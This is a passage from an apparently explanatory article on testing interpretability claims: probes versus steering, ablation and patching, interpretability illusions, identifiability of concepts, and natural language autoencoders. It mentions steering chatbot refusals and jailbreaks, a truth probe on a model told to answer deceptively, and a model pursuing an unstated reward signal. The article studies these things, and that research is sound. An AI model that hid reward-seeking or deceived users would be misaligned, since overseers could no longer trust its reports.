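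It is hard to test directly why Llama refused a request, but an experiment could test the narrower question of whether Llama refuses these requests less often when researchers suppress the concept.

The other behaviour was an arithmetic mistake that Llama often makes, answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering when it compared such numbers, and about 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases.

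Huang and colleagues report that Meng and colleagues (2024) had already traced Llama's errors on these comparisons to neurons related to dates, and that suppressing those neurons corrected the errors. This is good evidence that information about dates contributes to the errors. It doesn't establish that the decoder's concepts have the same effect, because Meng and colleagues changed individual neurons, not those concepts.

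The decoder mentioned legal liability more often than dates, so someone relying only on its answers would have had more confidence in the liability explanation, which nobody had tested. The explanation about dates is more credible because of an experiment that did not involve the decoder.

### Measuring both for the same direction

Well before concept decoders existed, researchers were comparing what they could decode from a model with what the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

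More recent experiments measure how well a direction in the activations predicts a concept and how much the same direction changes behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared a whole range of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ, the mean difference, is the average activation for examples with the concept minus the average for examples without it. Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researchers choose. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference. With a smaller λ, w compensates for variation unrelated to the concept, which can make it a better probe.

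The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering, however, worked best along directions closer to the mean difference. For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength along each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the effect of the mean difference.

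The most accurate probe can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose one activation equals c + n and another equals n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and n is normally distributed noise with variance 1. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives c exactly, so a probe with weights (1, −1) makes no mistakes. The mean difference is (1, 0), which has an AUC of only 0.76. If later layers use only the first activation, a push along the probe's direction moves that activation 71% as far as a push of the same size along the mean difference, because part of the push goes into the second activation. The second activation is useful for prediction because it contains only the noise to subtract and no information about the concept.

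The average effect of steering can also hide large differences between cases. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same models towards "unknown" on factual questions, hoping they would decline to answer instead of making mistakes. The share of refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among errors where the model's answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points among errors that the model repeated consistently.

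#### Inside a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that other researchers had built to detect truth, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these features first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

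They then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
| --- | --- |
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for removing the shared features. The probe-only features had relatively little effect on the model's answer.

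The comparison is somewhat less striking than it looks. Features chosen for their sensitivity to small changes should flip more answers, because that sensitivity is already a causal measure. The gap was also narrower on held-out data, at 12.2% against 8.5%. And the probe's features still flipped several times as many answers as random ones, so the probe was useful for choosing which features to test. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by how active they were as well as by alignment, those features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for those chosen by alignment alone.

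In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model did not become more accurate. These features affect the output, but they seem to push it towards the word "True" whether or not that is the correct answer. Someone who found that a "truth" concept was both decodable and causal might have expected changing it to affect the model's honesty.

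#### Mixed results elsewhere

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined errors by medical language models and found almost no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence on each case and the effect of steering on that case. Erasing the concept reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the erased direction overlapped with computation the model needed for the task. The paper also cites a report that steering worked for a concept that was not decodable.

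In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier scored 1.000 at identifying whether a statement was true. One of the trained models never answered truthfully in trials involving a rival, and adding small doses of the classifier's direction to its activations didn't change this in 1,000 trials. The largest dose was 8.6% of the typical size of the activations, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at higher doses.

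Sometimes the decoded direction does change behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction that distinguishes two languages reliably changed which language several models wrote in. Removing the direction left some information about language in the models, so it was probably one part of a broader representation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a direction learned from 200 questions to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On 617 other questions, steering along this direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction's effect of −0.8 points was indistinguishable from zero.

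Decodability is therefore a reasonable way to choose what to test, but these results don't support any rule for inferring causal effect from accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness and sentiment probes had almost the same AUC, but the two kinds differed greatly in how well they steered the model relative to the mean difference.

### How papers describe their evidence

Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's levels to audit 186 claims in 50 papers, scoring each claim's method and wording separately.

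| Level | Examples of methods | Examples of wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Linear probes, records of which features are active | "predicts", "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Steering, removing or replacing activations | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the number of levels by which the wording exceeds the method, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. One claim had no valid score. Of the other 185, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one level, and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. So 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the stronger wording.

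A claim can have a two-level gap only if the paper uses level 3 wording for purely observational evidence, for example by reporting a probe's accuracy as "the model encodes harmfulness". The audit classed 36 claims as observational, and 23 of them, almost two-thirds, had a two-level gap. The sample is small, but these claims are the most similar to those a team might make about a concept decoder.

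The percentages depend heavily on who classifies the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims with a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the models, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 41.9% this time. Agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction.

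When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that the researchers had found, the share fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. They stress that the result is not evidence that the findings are unreliable. They did not select the papers by a formal sampling procedure, and they did not lower a claim's level for hedges such as "may encode".

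How a claim is classified depends heavily on convention, as the treatment of "encodes" shows. The audit's codebook puts the word at level 3, but the same paper's checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that requires only associational evidence. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that used the word would have no gap between its claim and its evidence.

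Researchers can at least word their claims to match their evidence. In its report, the safety team could replace "the model refuses because the request is harmful" with "the decoder's output predicts whether the model refuses", and list the reason given in the decoder's output as an untested hypothesis.

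## Testing a decoded concept by changing activations

To test whether a chatbot refuses a request because it represents the request as harmful, a safety team can change the activations that supposedly represent harmfulness and run the chatbot again. This would distinguish the two imaginary chatbots whose decoders were equally accurate. Results from real networks are harder to interpret, because a change in behaviour may come from the concept or from the way the researchers altered the activations.

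### Removing, patching and steering

Suppose the decoder represents harmfulness by a direction v of length 1. For a list of activations a, the product v · a measures how strongly the concept is present. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the chatbot on a request and store the activations at the layer the decoder reads.
2. Calculate the strength of the concept, v · a.
3. Change the activations along v, leaving all directions at right angles to v as they were.
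4. Let the later layers continue from the changed activations, and record whether the chatbot refuses.
5. Repeat this for many requests. Compare the refusal rate with the rate for unchanged activations, and with the rate after changes of the same size in random directions.

There are three common ways to make the change in step 3. Removing the concept (ablation) and replacing its value (patching) use the same formula:

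a′ = a + (c − v · a) v

This sets the strength of the concept to c. For ablation, c is zero or the average strength over ordinary requests. For patching, c is the strength that the chatbot computed for a different request. Steering instead adds a fixed amount α, whatever the strength was before:

a′ = a + αv

If the concept's strength is 3 for a request about nerve agents and 0.5 for a request about bread, ablation changes the nerve-agent value to 0, and patching from the bread request changes it to 0.5. Steering the bread request with α = 4 raises the concept's strength from 0.5 to 4.5, which may be more than any real request produces.

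Researchers can also patch a whole component of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activations, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with those activations inserted. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

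If ablation lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests, some of those refusals depended on the direction. If patching the value from a harmful request into harmless ones raises the rate, that value is enough to produce some refusals. Joshi and colleagues accept such results as evidence that intervening at this point changes refusals under the tested conditions. The results don't show that the team has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work on new jailbreaks.

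Steering lets the team control refusals, but it gives them less information about what the direction represents. The direction might combine harmfulness with a general reluctance to answer. Before concluding that the chatbot has an internal variable for harmfulness, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction also works on other kinds of prompts, affects little else, and combines properly with the model's other computations.

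### Sufficiency and necessity

A concept is sufficient for refusal if adding it produces a refusal, and necessary if removing it prevents one. A concept can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose harmful requests activate two concepts in a chatbot, and harmless requests activate neither. Each concept is sufficient but not necessary if the chatbot refuses when either is present, and necessary but not sufficient if it refuses only when both are.

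| Experiment | Chatbot that needs either signal | Chatbot that needs both signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add signal 1 to a harmless request | Refuses | Answers |
| Remove signal 1 from a harmful request | Refuses | Answers |

Signal 1 contributes to refusals in both chatbots. But a team that only removed it would miss its role in the chatbot that refuses when either signal is present, and a team that only added it would miss its role in the one that refuses only when both are present. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse other researchers' recommendation to test both removing and adding a signal.

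This problem also occurs in real models. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding that some components of large language models are normally inactive but take over when researchers remove another component. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

The safety claim determines whether a team must show that a concept is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. A team that wants to trigger refusals by adding a concept must show that adding it is sufficient to cause them. But if a team claims its model can't deceive users once a "deception" concept has been removed, it must show that the concept is necessary for deception, and also rule out other ways the model could deceive them.

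### Editing an explanation

These tests need a direction in activation space, but many concept decoders produce only text. Natural language autoencoders have a reconstructor that turns a text explanation back into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to test explanations by editing them.

They first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rhyming couplet to complete, which began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Without any intervention, it ended the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

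Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then steered the model along this difference, at the line break only:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its length, and α sets the strength. For example, at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as h.

At that strength and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an autoencoder trained at the layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

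The experiment shows that the edited text corresponds to a direction that can change the rhyme. However, "mouse" appears many times in the edited explanation, so the added vector may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. The edit also changed several words, including some in invented details, so the result doesn't show which parts of the explanation were right.

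Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided the problem of repeated words in another experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system message contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned the reward, although the model never did.

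The researchers edited the explanations to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and added the average at a single token, the bracket that closed the reward formula. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers.

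This is better evidence than the rhyme. A vector that only made words from the edited text more likely would promote "penalty", not odd numbers. To change the answer, the vector probably had to affect information about the reward that the model used when choosing a number. The random vector helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have worked equally well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. But the model gives odd numbers by default, so the edit may have only erased the information that even numbers were rewarded, without making the model believe they were penalised. The team could test this by asking for any whole number. If the model believes in the penalty, it should give fewer even numbers than it does without a reward formula, whereas if it has only lost the information, it should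 give about as many.

The behaviour was also fragile. It depended on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even the numerical details of running the model, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment therefore supports a claim about one artificial set-up, not about how Opus 4.6 usually responds to rewards.

### Dormant pathways

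An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The later layers may then respond in ways that have little to do with how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues show how this can make a direction appear to carry a concept when it doesn't.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output, using three internal units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

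Unit 1 contains x, but its output weight is zero, so it can't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in a value from the input 5, either in unit 3 or along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes units 1 and 2.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
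| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched in unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the mixed direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. Along the mixed direction, the two inputs differ because of unit 1, and the patch copies part of that difference into unit 2. Unit 2 then changes the output, which it never does on a real input.

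Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model usually continues with "Mary". They trained directions in two places so that patching along either one would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. One was inside the MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The other was in the running total to which every layer adds its results. The figures show how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

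| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Replacing all the MLP's activations, including that direction, slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The MLP computes 3,072 internal numbers but outputs only 768, so changes in at least three-quarters of the internal dimensions don't affect its output. In the running total, by contrast, the direction worked almost as well without the part that the main components for this task don't read. Makelov and colleagues treat this as an example of successful patching, so they don't object to the method in general.

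#### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and say such directions reflect how networks represent information. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so even a faithful representation will often have a disconnected part.

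They support this with the three-unit network. Unit 3 is the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), but it also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they removed this part and patched with what was left, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The patch kept only 20% of its effect, so the test for an illusion wrongly rejected the faithful direction.

But this calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the patch changes the output fully to 5, because it sets the only combination of units that the output uses. The mixed direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes the test. The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network this small, and the example doesn't refute the GPT-2 result.

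Wu and colleagues also note that patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They regularly get much higher figures, such as about 85% in a study of another model, and interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so patching one of them is significant if it removes nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, even if it rarely changes the answer.

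Some of the disagreement is about words. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles of the three units depend partly on how the units are described, because rotating the coordinates can make the mixed direction the faithful one. They argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to combine activations from different components. A safety team can use their checks without settling this. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the team shouldn't conclude that the model normally uses that direction to carry the concept.

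### When any algorithm fits

Some researchers test a whole algorithm instead of one concept. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might first work out the order of the names and then use it to choose the answer. Researchers train an alignment map, which translates activations into new variables, one of which represents the order of the names. They replace that variable's value with its value from another sentence, translate all the variables back into activations and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm would after the same swap.

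Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
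- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The first two assumptions show why this is possible. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by identifying the input and rearranging the activations so that each swap leads to the required answer.

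Sutter and colleagues also tested language models that didn't meet the last assumption. With a flexible map, the algorithm for the order of names scored 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the score came close to 100% only once the model had finished training. So even a perfect score may not be evidence of what the network learned if the map is very flexible, though a high score with a simple map can be.

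The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the perfect map from limited data. Sutter and colleagues call such a map a form of "extreme overfitting". For one algorithm on a small network, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried, probably because even the most flexible one was too small.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that the method is empty. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, because any map of this kind lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. They add that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. A contrived map is unlikely to do this, because it has little connection to how the network itself handles new inputs.

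Under this reply, the word "implements" still applies, but it means much less than a safety team would want it to. The team should keep the map simple, test it on kinds of input it wasn't trained on, and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

### Counterfactuals and exact reruns

These experiments measure average effects, so they don't show whether a chatbot that complied with a particular jailbreak would have refused if it had recognised the harm. Joshi and colleagues hold that such counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Following Pearl, they divide the reasoning into three steps: inferring the unrecorded factors that led to the actual response, changing the variable of interest, and working out the new response with those factors held fixed. In their view, patching carries out the change but doesn't supply the causal model that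 the other two steps require.

For a language model, however, an engineer can record everything that affects the response: the weights, the prompt, the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) and the numerical settings of the computer. The engineer can then rerun the model with one activation changed to get the exact counterfactual response.

Suppose the chatbot refuses when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability of refusing. For the jailbreak, this probability was 0.6 and the number was 0.7, so the chatbot answered. If changing one activation raises the probability to 0.9, the chatbot refuses when rerun with the same seed, because the number is still 0.7. If the number had been 0.95, the chatbot would have answered even with the change. We can distinguish these two cases by rerunning the chatbot, but not by measuring the average effect of the change.

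Joshi and colleagues' claim is too strong for questions about raw activations, because the network itself is the causal model they ask for and the engineer has a complete copy. The engineer can use it to find out what would have happened if activation 1,207 had been 3.1. But the investigator asked about recognising harm, and many different changes to the activations could count as a change in whether the model recognises harm.

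Suppose a chatbot has two relevant activations, h₁ and h₂. A decoder outputs "harmful" when h₁ + h₂ is at least 4, and the chatbot refuses when h₁ is at least 3. On the jailbreak, both activations are 1.

| Change | Decoder's report | Chatbot's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: (1, 1) | Not harmful | Answers |
| Raise h₁: (3, 1) | Harmful | Refuses |
| Raise h₂: (1, 3) | Harmful | Answers |

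An engineer can verify every row by running the chatbot, but these runs don't show which change matches the description "if it had recognised the harm". The decoder detects recognition of the harm after either change, yet the two changes lead to opposite answers.

Joshi and colleagues' objection holds here, because someone must first specify how the concept relates to the activations. The investigator can reduce the problem by choosing a set of plausible changes in advance, such as patches from 100 similar requests that the chatbot did recognise as harmful. If all 100 reruns end in a refusal, the answer depends much less on the choice of change. If only 60 do, the question has no single answer until the investigator defines more precisely what recognising harm means.

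### Training explainers on the results of interventions

Running such experiments for every concept and request would be slow. Researchers can instead train a decoder to predict the results, so that its score depends on causal effects rather than associations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Two of them, Vincent Huang and Jacob Steinhardt, also worked on the Predictive Concept Decoder.

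In their patching task, Qwen processes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace its activations at one token, across a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes, and to what. An explainer receives the sentence, the position of the change and the inserted activations, and has to predict the result without running the experiment. The researchers balanced the examples so that the answer changed about half the time at each position and in each group of layers. An explainer therefore couldn't do well just by learning where patches usually change the answer.

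A related task changes the input instead of the activations. Qwen answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Exactly right about patching | Exactly right about removing the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
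| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the data so that the answer changed in about half the cases. Explainers also did better when they started as a copy of the model they were explaining. The researchers attribute this to privileged access to the model's own internals. A simpler explanation is that a copy of Qwen is already equipped to process Qwen's activations. Under either explanation, a safety team would do better to start with a copy of the model it wants to explain.

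The 64.0% is still a held-out accuracy, but it measures how well the explainer predicts the outcome of an intervention. This gives direct evidence that the explainer can predict what happens when someone changes the model, which no score for continuing web text could provide. The evidence covers patches between simple factual sentences. Part of each answer may also come from general knowledge, since an explainer that recognises "Rome" in the inserted activations can guess that a changed answer will be "Italy". General knowledge is less help in predicting whether the answer changes at all. On that task, the trained Qwen scored 80.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed changes and false alarms, where random guessing would score about 50.

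There is little later evidence on whether this works for behaviour that matters to safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose training future verbalisers to predict the results of patching, alongside their other tasks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that none of the existing tools they tested helped a model predict the effects of editing a prompt, but those tools had been built for other purposes.

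A team could train an explainer on its own chatbot with questions like "If we set this concept to its value from a harmless request, will the chatbot still refuse?" The team would have to test the explainer on concepts, layers and kinds of request absent from its training data to see whether it has learned more than patterns specific to one experiment. Even then, Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. An explainer that gets more than a third of patching results wrong is more useful for choosing experiments than for replacing them.

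## When different explanations predict equally well

Two explainers might both predict every patching result correctly yet give different accounts of the chatbot. The safety team could not then use their scores to decide which account to put in its report. Whether that matters depends on what the team wants to know.

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if someone could calculate it exactly. "How often does the decoder predict refusals correctly?" and "How strongly does this request activate the harmfulness concept?" have different estimands, and the evidence may settle one but not the other. Let E be the equivalence class of explanations that the evidence leaves open, and let Q(e) be the answer that explanation e gives to the team's question. The answer is identified when

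Q(e) = Q(e′) for every e and e′ in E

So the team can have an identified answer without having a unique explanation.

### Rotating two factors

Suppose that a chatbot's activations depend on two hidden factors, the harmfulness of the request (z₁) and the hostility of its tone (z₂). The factors are independent, and each is normally distributed (Gaussian) with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

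u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new factors are also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, because the probability density of two such factors depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². An autoencoder that finds the new factors rebuilds the activations exactly as well as one that finds the old ones, because its decoder can undo the rotation.

| Request | Harmfulness z₁ | Hostility z₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
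| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, in a neutral tone | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary, in a hostile tone | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

A researcher who looked at the first request might label u₂ "harmful request", but u₂ is just as high for the second. If an engineer then set u₂ to 0 to remove harmfulness from the first request, its harmfulness would fall only from 2 to 1, and its hostility would change from 0 to −1.

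The same thing can happen with any invertible map, meaning any change that another map can exactly undo. If r is the encoder, q the decoder and g an invertible map, then

‖x − q(r(x))‖² = ‖x − q(g⁻¹(g(r(x))))‖²

The right-hand side describes a different autoencoder, with g added to its encoder and g⁻¹ to its decoder. It has different internal factors but the same error. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues conclude that a label such as "speech" or "music" on one factor is unstable, because an equally good solution may blend speech and music.

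Restricting the autoencoder rules out some of the explanations that would otherwise predict equally well. For example, Huang and colleagues' encoder can keep only 16 concepts per token, and a rotation would usually spread one active concept over many. But several sets of sparse concepts may still score about equally well, so such a limit does not by itself guarantee a unique explanation.

### Conditions that restore uniqueness

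Rotation is a special problem of Gaussian factors, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a more general version affects all independent factors with a probability density. If there are at least two factors, infinitely many invertible maps f exist such that

f(z) has the same distribution as z, and ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j

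The second condition means that every new factor depends on every old one. A method that receives only the data can't determine whether z or f(z) produced it, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

The theorem rules out a method that works on arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method with suitable assumptions could exploit. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

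It helps to assume that the factors are not Gaussian and that the data are linear mixtures of them. Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the new factors are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme the other has to be 0. A method that looks for independent factors can therefore reject the rotation and recover the original factors, apart from their order and scale. If the mixing can be nonlinear, however, different sets of independent factors can again fit the data equally well, even when the original factors are uniform.

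Another approach is to collect pairs of texts in which some concepts change and others stay the same. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of a pretty pink frame and an ugly grey one. The frames also differ in texture, but both are round. Nobody has to label which concepts changed. If the model encodes concepts linearly, the difference between the two activations is

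δᶻ = A δᶜ

Here δᶜ lists how much each concept changed, and A contains one direction for each concept. A sparse shift autoencoder learns to rebuild δᶻ using as few changed concepts as possible.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues proved that without the preference for few changes, this method recovers the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixing, which could include the 45-degree rotation. With that preference, only the order and scale of the concepts remain undetermined. This result requires that, for any two concepts, each changes in some pairs where the other doesn't. It also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, and the activations to have enough dimensions to keep the changing concepts apart.

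The chatbot's two factors show why the variation is needed. The table shows how many factors change in each kind of pair, first for the true concepts and then for their sum and difference.

| What differs between the two requests | True concepts that change | Mixed factors that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness only | 1 | 2 |
| Hostility only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The true concepts need fewer changes than the mixed factors in the first two kinds of pair. If harmfulness and hostility always change together, the data contain only the third kind, where the mixed factors are just as sparse as the true ones. The autoencoder may then learn two factors that each combine harm with hostility, and more pairs of the same kind will not separate them. The team would have to add polite requests for weapons and rude requests for bread recipes.

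A team can more easily check whether its pairs vary in this way than whether the model encodes concepts linearly. Neither check would show that the chatbot uses the concept.

### An autoencoder that started from false statements

Natural language autoencoders have no comparable guarantee. If a verbaliser consistently swapped the words "French" and "German", the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, leaving the reconstruction error unchanged. The main obstacle to such a code is that training begins with a verbaliser that imitates Claude's descriptions of text.

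A 2026 experiment tested how much the result depends on those descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. One started from ordinary descriptions, and the other started from descriptions for which they had told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but completely false. For instance, Claude's description of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each autoencoder made about 1,000 new texts.

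| | Normal start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start came within 0.02 of the other's score, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, so anyone looking only at the score would have been unlikely to notice the problem. Anthropic had reached 0.75 on the same model, and the researchers attribute that larger gap to using only 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000.

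The experiment compares a normal version whose claims were rarely plausible with one whose claims almost never were. The plausible share of the normal version's claims fell by almost two-thirds while reinforcement learning was improving its score.

The researchers suggest two explanations, and both could be right. The first, which has more direct support, is that a few accurate details may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Even when Claude wrote false descriptions, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

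"Plausible" here means that a claim fits the text. The researchers avoided "true" because nobody knows what Qwen was computing. A claim could fit the text but be wrong about the computation, or in principle the reverse.

The result comes from one small, dated model and limited data, and better tools may have less of a problem. In Anthropic's tests, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained only 61% of the variance, yet 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible. Training also removed some unhelpful text. When Claude ended every description with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the autoencoder's output within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But false statements that differ between activations can help the reconstructor, in which case removing them would not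 improve the score.

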